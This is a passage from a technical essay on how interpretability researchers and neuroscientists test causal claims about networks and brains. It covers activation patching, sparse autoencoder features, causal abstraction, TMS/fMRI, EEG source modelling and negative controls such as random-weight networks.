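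| How the network computes C | Arrows into C | C if A = 1 and a researcher sets B to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3A | From A | 3 |
| 3B | From B | 0 |
| 2A + B | From both | 2 |

All three are consistent with the order of the layers and fit any number of recordings perfectly. Only the intervention distinguishes them, as with is_x in the frac_prevs model.

Exact copies are an extreme case of a common problem, which arises because the input determines a network's activations. In a noisy system, B would sometimes vary while A stayed the same, and a regression could use that variation to separate their effects. In a network, B can't vary independently of the earlier activations that determine it, so the analyst has to assume something about the form of the equations.

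Missing common causes are another problem. All the attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and *Transformer Connectomics* reports that this shared input inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. The paper reduces the effect by removing the part of each head's activity that follows the overall size of the residual stream, but acknowledges that the remaining correlations cannot distinguish a direct influence from an indirect one or a shared cause.

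### Why a feature's score does not predict its effect

Researchers often find features by looking for ones that are active when a model behaves in a certain way, then change those features to control the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the first step generally cannot predict the result of the second. Let H be the activations, F(H) the output, and Δ the change a researcher makes to H. For a small change, the average effect is

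α = average of Δ · ∇F(H)

Here ∇F is the gradient of F. Ordinary prompts give the value of F only at the activations they produce. Two versions of F can agree at all those points but respond differently to a change in a direction along which the recorded activations never vary. Any correlation, regression or significance test on the recordings gives the same result for both versions, so it cannot determine the size of α or even its sign.

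Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two activations always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first activation predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output won't change.

They also give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. An observational method ranked one SAE feature as the most important, but removing it barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing their results, so their broader tests are better evidence.

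Those tests covered four models and eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic. The table compares predictions from a regression on each feature's activity with predictions from gradients.

| Model | Gradient-based effect as a share of the regression's prediction (median) | Correct sign, regression | Correct sign, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 22% | 91% |
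| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 17% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 35% | 97% |

The first column of figures shows results for small pushes along a feature's direction, where the gradient closely matched the measured effect. The other two columns show results for removing a feature completely.

The regression's signs look worse than guessing partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted zero for the many features that affected the output from earlier tokens but were never active at the last one. Averaging over all the tokens fixed most of this problem, but the regression still overestimated the effects overall.

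The recordings were also limited, because Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven similar prompts. The activations in each group can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical push lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but the theorem would still apply to any left uncovered.

When the researchers pushed a feature to five times its highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. Calculating a gradient also requires the model's weights, so someone with only recorded activations can't do it.

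### How patching tests an arrow

Activation patching, the swap that Gupta and colleagues used to train their planted circuits, directly tests an arrow from an internal activation to the output. The researcher saves the activation from a run on one input, the source, and inserts it into a run on another, the target. The later layers then run normally. If the output changes, the activation affects it, at least under this replacement. Causal abstraction uses the same procedure to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The source is 4, 5, 6, so S is 9, and the target is 1, 2, 3. If the network follows this algorithm, moving only S into the target run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's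 output matches the prediction.

The researcher also has to find where the network stores S, which may be spread over several neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, swaps the relevant coordinates and converts the result back.

For example, suppose S is the sum of two neurons, whose values are (2, 1) for the target and (7, 2) for the source. Swapping only the first neuron gives (7, 1), so S becomes 8 and the output is 11. If the researcher instead uses the neurons' sum and difference as coordinates, the target is (3, 1) and the source is (9, 5). Swapping only the sum gives (9, 1), which corresponds to neuron values of (5, 4). S is now 9, and the output is 12, as predicted.

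Distributed alignment search learns these coordinates by training them to produce the predicted answers, so the test may succeed only because of that training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible conversion can match any network to any algorithm. The test is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the conversion, usually by requiring it to be linear.

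Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they relate brain activity to a computer model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known examples of pretrained large language models storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but cites examples in small networks trained on symbol sequences.

### When several explanations pass

A linear conversion can still leave many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It was trained on XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

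In one study, a neural network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The study also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Because both algorithms had perfect matches, a perfect score on this interventional test did not show which one the network used.

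The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The network's weights specify exactly how each neuron affects the next, so it has one causal structure, not 910,000. The ambiguity arises when researchers replace that full description with a simpler one. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it offers few chances to rule out an explanation. A language task might rule out more explanations, but nobody can search a large model exhaustively to find out.

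Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network. But this holds only where the explanations give the same predictions. If two graphs give different predictions for the effect of changing a particular neuron, a researcher who wants to change that neuron needs to know which graph is right.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions to explain how claims can go beyond the evidence. For a model that refuses harmful requests, researchers can ask whether an activation predicts refusal, whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, and whether changing it would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. Evidence that answers an earlier question does not by itself answer a later one.

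A successful patch shows that changing some components is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that those components are necessary or that no others could do the same. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may have meant loosely.

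### How interventions can mislead

Changing one feature may change several properties, so an analyst could see a real effect but draw its arrow from the wrong property. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied how SAE features in two language models responded. Most features tracked only one property, though capturing a property well generally took about ten features. Yet changing the best feature for one property often changed others too.

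An intervention can also have the wrong sign. Bal's first steering test always increased the matched SAE latent, although some latents pointed in the opposite direction to the feature they matched.

An intervention can also create activations that the network never produces on its own. Suppose a pair of activations (h₁, h₂) always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). The sum h₁ + h₂ then never exceeds √2, about 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0. Replacing the first value in (0, 1) with the first value from (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, and the neuron outputs 0.5. The intervention has revealed a connection that exists in the weights but plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

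Grant and colleagues found that all three methods they tested, including SAE reconstruction and distributed alignment search, produced unnatural activations. These can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. The researchers also trained an alignment to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, which worked without losing accuracy in a seven-billion-parameter model. This reduces the risk but doesn't show that the remaining differences are harmless.

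Removing a feature can also understate its role if the network has a backup, as with the attention heads in GPT-2 small. In a preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to depend on it. Other features may carry the same information, or the model may recover it from another token.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features that respond to only one word. Removing them significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of a model. But with the LlamaScope family of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the word stayed within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Removal did more lasting damage with two other families. A feature's apparent importance can therefore depend on the SAE used,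 even when the language model is the same.

*Many Are My Names* avoids the problem of redundancy by adding to a feature instead of removing it, since backup copies cannot cancel an added signal. But adding a large amount can push the activations outside their normal range.

### Stimulating a brain and recording its blood flow

In people, researchers can intervene with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a magnetic pulse to activate neurons near the surface of the brain. Bossus, Dickson and colleagues (2025) combined TMS with fMRI in *Causal Connectivity Maps Derived from Single-Pulse Interleaved TMS/fMRI*. They stimulated sites at the front of the brain in 105 people and sites lower on the side in 88, delivering the pulses in 0.4-second gaps between images.

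The BOLD signal decreased in the deep region each set of sites was meant to reach, the subgenual cingulate for the frontal sites and the amygdala for the lower sites.

The scanner still records a slow blood response, but the delay can no longer lead the analyst to draw the arrow backwards. In the earlier example, the analyst had to infer from two BOLD signals whether area A or area B acted first. Here the researchers know when and where they delivered the pulse, so any response it caused several seconds later must have started with the stimulation. As in the optogenetic experiments on animals, they know less about the route the signal took.

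Researchers also can't easily check the first step, because a single pulse activates so few neurons that fMRI often detects no change directly under the coil. The falling BOLD signals do not establish that the pulse made the deep regions less active, since most of the negative responses that researchers could classify in the oxygen study came with higher oxygen use.

The pulse can also affect the brain through sensation, because people feel it on the scalp and may find it uncomfortable. Bossus and colleagues adjusted for discomfort ratings and for activity in areas that process touch. Stimulating either set of sites still produced responses in several of the same places, including part of the visual cortex. Some of these responses may reflect the experience of being stimulated rather than a pathway from the stimulated site.

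With TMS, researchers are therefore uncertain mainly about the effect, because they know roughly where the pulse landed but see only a filtered response. When they change a feature in a neural network, they can read the response exactly, but they are uncertain about the cause because the feature is itself an estimate.

### Using correlations to decide where to intervene

Bossus and colleagues used resting fMRI scans to choose stimulation sites on each person's cortex where activity was related to activity in the deep target. They also cite earlier experiments in patients with depression, in which stimulating positively correlated sites produced stronger responses in the subgenual cingulate than stimulating negatively correlated ones. Correlations can thus help researchers find an influence, though they cannot prove that one exists.

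*Transformer Connectomics* proposes a similar role for correlations in AI. It measured how strongly each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads wrote to the residual stream on 100,000 tokens of varied text. It then grouped heads whose activity rose and fell together, and compared the groups with the known circuit for indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had used interventions to identify that circuit's 26 heads and their seven roles.

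On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the groups scored 0.37 to 0.41. The same analysis of a network with random weights scored 0.05. A stricter comparison, which kept the groups but shuffled the roles among the 26 heads, averaged about 0.17. The correlations therefore contain some information about the roles, but not most of the structure.

The score covers only heads already known to belong to the circuit. It doesn't test whether the method could pick those 26 out of all 144, as a researcher looking for a new circuit would need to do. The groups also have no arrows, and the analysis leaves out the MLPs.

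The main advantage of such maps is that they take little compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the whole analysis, including the statistical tests, took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers also don't have to choose a task first, so they could use the maps to decide which pairs of heads to patch.

For a model with open weights and a known task, gradients are a strong alternative to correlations because they need only one backward pass per prompt. In every model and task that Guo and colleagues tested, removing sets of features chosen by gradient changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation. Correlations are more useful when researchers have recordings but no weights, as with brains.

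## How far does a passed test carry over to a system whose structure is unknown?

Researchers test causal-graph methods on systems such as compiled programs, whose designers already know the correct graph, to decide whether to trust the methods on systems whose structure is unknown. They reason that if a method recovers the known graph, its graph of an unknown system should be believed too.

A passed test carries over to another system only if the two systems are alike in whatever made the method succeed. The filter has to be similar. Deconvolution restored the right driver in the epileptic rats, whose regions had very different blood responses, but it made most methods agree less well with the macaque tracing data. The noise has to be similar too, since the best pipeline for simulated EEG networks changed with the noise level. The kind of mechanism also has to be similar, since Patel's tau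 beat Granger causality at finding directions in *NetSim*, but the ranking reversed in the rats. Differences in the size of the system and the density of its connections can make a graph unreliable even if the method's error rates stay the same.

### The same error rates in a larger system

Suppose a method finds 90% of the true connections and wrongly accepts 1% of the absent ones. The table compares its results on a small, dense system and a large, sparse one.

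| | Small test system | Large unknown system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible connections | 100 | 10,000 |
| True connections | 30 | 100 |
| True connections found | 27 | 90 |
| False connections accepted | 0.7 | 99 |
| Precision | 97% | 48% |

About one arrow in 40 is wrong in the small system, and about half are wrong in the large one. To keep precision at 97% in the large system, the method could accept only about one in 4,200 absent connections.

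The small system has too few absent connections, only 70, to check this. Even if a method accepted none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the errors are independent). At that rate, only 18% of its arrows in the large system would be right.

Jumps in size like this are normal. The planted circuits that language-model agents had to explain averaged about two components, while Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active latents, and so up to 27,000 pairs, at each token. A researcher could report the expected precision for a system of that size, but would first have to guess what fraction of the possible connections are real. With 500 true connections among the 10,000 instead of 100, the precision would be 83%.

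### When the test data come from the method's own equations

Simulating a recording requires a forward model. If the analyst then inverts the simulated data with the same model, the method gets an advantage it would not have with a real recording. This practice is called the inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the name to Colton and Kress, whose textbook warned that the practice leads to trivial inversions.

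Simulating data with one model and inverting them with another shows how much a test can gain from using the same model for both. Akalin Acar and Makeig, in *Effect of forward model errors on EEG source localization*, built head models from the MRI scans of four people and simulated the voltages that single sources would produce at 256 electrodes. They added no noise, so inverting them with the same head models should have put almost every source in the right place. When they used template heads instead, the best template gave median errors of 4.1 to 6.2 millimetres, and errors reached about 20 millimetres at the base of the brain. In another test, they changed only the assumed conductivity of the skull. The simulation assumed that brain tissue conducts 25 times as well as the skull, and the inversion assumed 80 times. The estimated sources moved outwards by a median of 12.4 millimetres.

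Errors in the head model also distort estimated connections. Cho, Vorwerk and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of the head model on EEG and MEG source connectivity analysis*, simulated one source driving another in a detailed head model, then estimated the connection with simpler ones. Leaving out the fluid around the brain, or the difference between grey and white matter, caused considerable errors. Imaginary coherence, which ignores coupling without a lag, was relatively unaffected by the extra leakage between sources, but a directed measure related to Granger causality was not. A test that used the same head model for simulation and estimation could have missed this difference.

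Haufe and Ewald acknowledge this problem in their EEG benchmark and recommend inverting the data with a different head model from the one used to simulate it. Their example pipeline used the same head model for both steps, and its average score for direction was still zero, so a wrong head model can't explain that score.

Wirgin thinks the warning against the inverse crime goes too far. Suppose an unknown quantity p produces the recording p + 0.5p². If p is 0.4, the recording is 0.48. An analyst who assumes the recording equals p will get an estimate that is 20% too high, however good the algorithm. A failure on data from a different model may therefore come from the mismatch between the models rather than from the method.

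Using the same model to generate and invert the data can also reveal that a problem has no unique answer. In another of Wirgin's examples, a wave reflects off a mirror whose position is unknown. Even though the analyst knows the exact equation for the reflection, a measurement at one frequency fits infinitely many mirror positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. Measurements at other frequencies can rule out the false positions.

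*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers methods for imaging electrical conductivity inside the body, sensibly suggests that researchers first use the same model to generate the data and reconstruct from it, to check that the program works at all, and then generate new data with an independent model.

### Do planted features repeat the inverse crime?

Most tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with planted features partly repeat the inverse crime, because they generate the activations from the same equation that SAEs assume. But an SAE still has to learn the feature directions, whereas an EEG analyst who commits the inverse crime already knows the lead field. These tests are therefore far from trivial, and SAEs often fail them.

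Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results with planted features carry over to language models because several known patterns appear in both. For example, Matryoshka SAEs identify concepts well in both settings despite reconstructing activations poorly. They knew of these patterns beforehand, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A better argument is that the main ranking of designs stayed the same when they varied the correlations between features, the frequency of features and the depth of the hierarchy. Nobody knows the right settings for a real model, so a ranking that holds across many settings is more likely to apply to it.

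An SAE may not recover as large a share of a real model's features as it does of planted ones. TopK SAEs recovered almost every planted direction in the easiest synthetic test, but an SAE matched the known units of a small language model poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it uses their planted features to check whether indirect scores track an SAE's true quality. A score that tracks quality on synthetic activations may not do so on a language model.

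*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the planted concepts break an SAE's assumptions. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a straight boundary. Each concept was a cluster of points in two dimensions, with some clusters far from the centre and others close to it. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. Both SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster and never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one.

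A second test used five concepts that spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE, which has a fixed number of active latents, explained 80% of a concept's variance only when that number exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. An analyst who tested only concepts with the same number of dimensions would never see this failure.

Hindupur and colleagues built a new SAE, SpaDE, which describes each activation by its distance from a set of landmark points. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this view of concepts as points with the usual view of them as directions. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, but Hindupur and colleagues had designed it for data of that kind, so this result has the same weakness as the tests they criticise. They also trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, and SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly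 from its activations. This is better evidence because the activations came from training and the grammar supplied the correct labels.

### Tests in which the right answer is "nothing"

A negative control is a system in which the researcher knows the effect is absent. The best-known example in brain imaging is the dead salmon scan of 2009. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the scan's false findings to a failure to correct for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 10,000 voxels of pure noise at a threshold of 0.001, about ten will appear to respond.

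The salmon test could expose an analysis that skipped this correction. But a dead fish has no blood flow, so the test could not have revealed the false causal arrows that may follow blood vessels in living people. A more demanding control keeps the filter and removes only the effect being tested for. Haufe and Ewald include such a control, using simulated recordings in which the two sources are independent but the head still mixes their signals.

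For AI models, *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

One experiment applied this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. Simple classifiers predicted from its activations whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the 100 random copies. In a similar test with parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

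Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's word vectors, before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the apparent map was already in the word vectors.

Comparing a trained network with copies whose layers have random weights can refute the claim that training the layers produced a pattern. It can't show that the information is missing or unused, since random layers pass on much of what they receive. It also provides little evidence about individual arrows in a causal graph, because forcing one activation to a new value usually changes later ones even in a random network. An arrow drawn in such a network may be correct even though the network has learned nothing. If the trained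 network outperforms its random copies, several incompatible graphs may still fit it equally well.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different control, an artificial partner for every feature. This partner, called a knockoff, imitates the feature's correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar fits one regression to all the features and knockoffs, then calculates

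W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature has no link to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance.

Enkhbayar analysed the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The method selected 129 features, each with a W of at least 0.158. The target false discovery rate of 10% allowed at most 11 features to have a W of −0.158 or lower. By the method's slightly cautious formula, up to about 12 of the 129 may be false discoveries.

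The remaining 75% of the features need not be noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar concludes they are. A feature for place names may be real but have nothing to do with sentiment, and the test can miss weak links. The selected features may not be causes, because the method relates them to labels that people gave the sentences and does not test whether the model uses them. The guarantee also requires the right distribution for the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with bell curves, although SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero.

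### Testing a graph with the interventions that built it

Researchers who study trained language models have no planted circuit to compare with, so they usually validate a graph by intervening, often with the same interventions they used to build it. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, call this validation circularity and list it among the limitations of their method. Their method discards features whose removal barely affects performance, then judges the circuit by how well the model performs with everything outside it removed.

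Reusing the same prompts can make a chance result look like a real effect. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 features that have no average effect, and the choice of prompts adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will be about 3.2. Measuring that feature again on the same prompts will give 3.2 again, because the network is deterministic, but fresh prompts will give about 0. *The Dead Salmons* cites work showing a similar mistake in brain imaging, where analyses that reused their data produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

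Fresh prompts don't help if the intervention can't distinguish between the candidate graphs. The earlier network outputs the larger of A and B. If both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, setting A to 0 never changes the output, so a circuit containing only B will pass this test on any number of prompts. *The Dead Salmons* works through this case and shows that forcing A to 1 when X is 0 exposes the error. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

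A stronger test of a causal graph is to record its predictions for interventions that weren't used to build it, then run those interventions. The most useful interventions are those for which rival graphs predict different results. Each added intervention may rule out some of the graphs that still fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose a redundant route, so a graph that passes a few of these tests may still be incomplete.

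Outsiders can also keep the correct answers secret. Haufe and Ewald published 100 simulated recordings without the true connections and offered to score other researchers' estimates of those connections.

### What imperfect tests can eliminate

A test can rule out bad methods without resembling a real brain or language model in every way. Haufe and Ewald argue that if a method can't handle two sources where only one influences the other, researchers should doubt whether it suits EEG at all. Their argument is convincing when the test is an easier version of the real problem. A method that draws arrows between independent sources in a simulated head is unlikely to do better in a real head, where there are more sources and the head model is less accurate.

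The argument is weaker when the test is different rather than easier. A ReLU SAE that fails on an inner cluster may still work well for any concept that a straight boundary can separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also read too much into failure when they conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that the SAEs need improvement, but the assumption could also be wrong.

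Passing a test is weaker evidence that a method works if bad methods often pass too. Suppose 10% of methods would work on the real system, and that all of these pass a test, along with 30% of the others. A method that passes then has a 27% chance of working. Passing a second test raises that chance to 55% if bad methods also pass it 30% of the time, independently of the first. But if both tests use the same equations, the same bad methods may pass both, in which case the chance stays at 27%. Once a method has passed one *NetSim* simulation, passing a single test with implanted electrodes is therefore stronger evidence that it works than passing several more simulations of the same kind.
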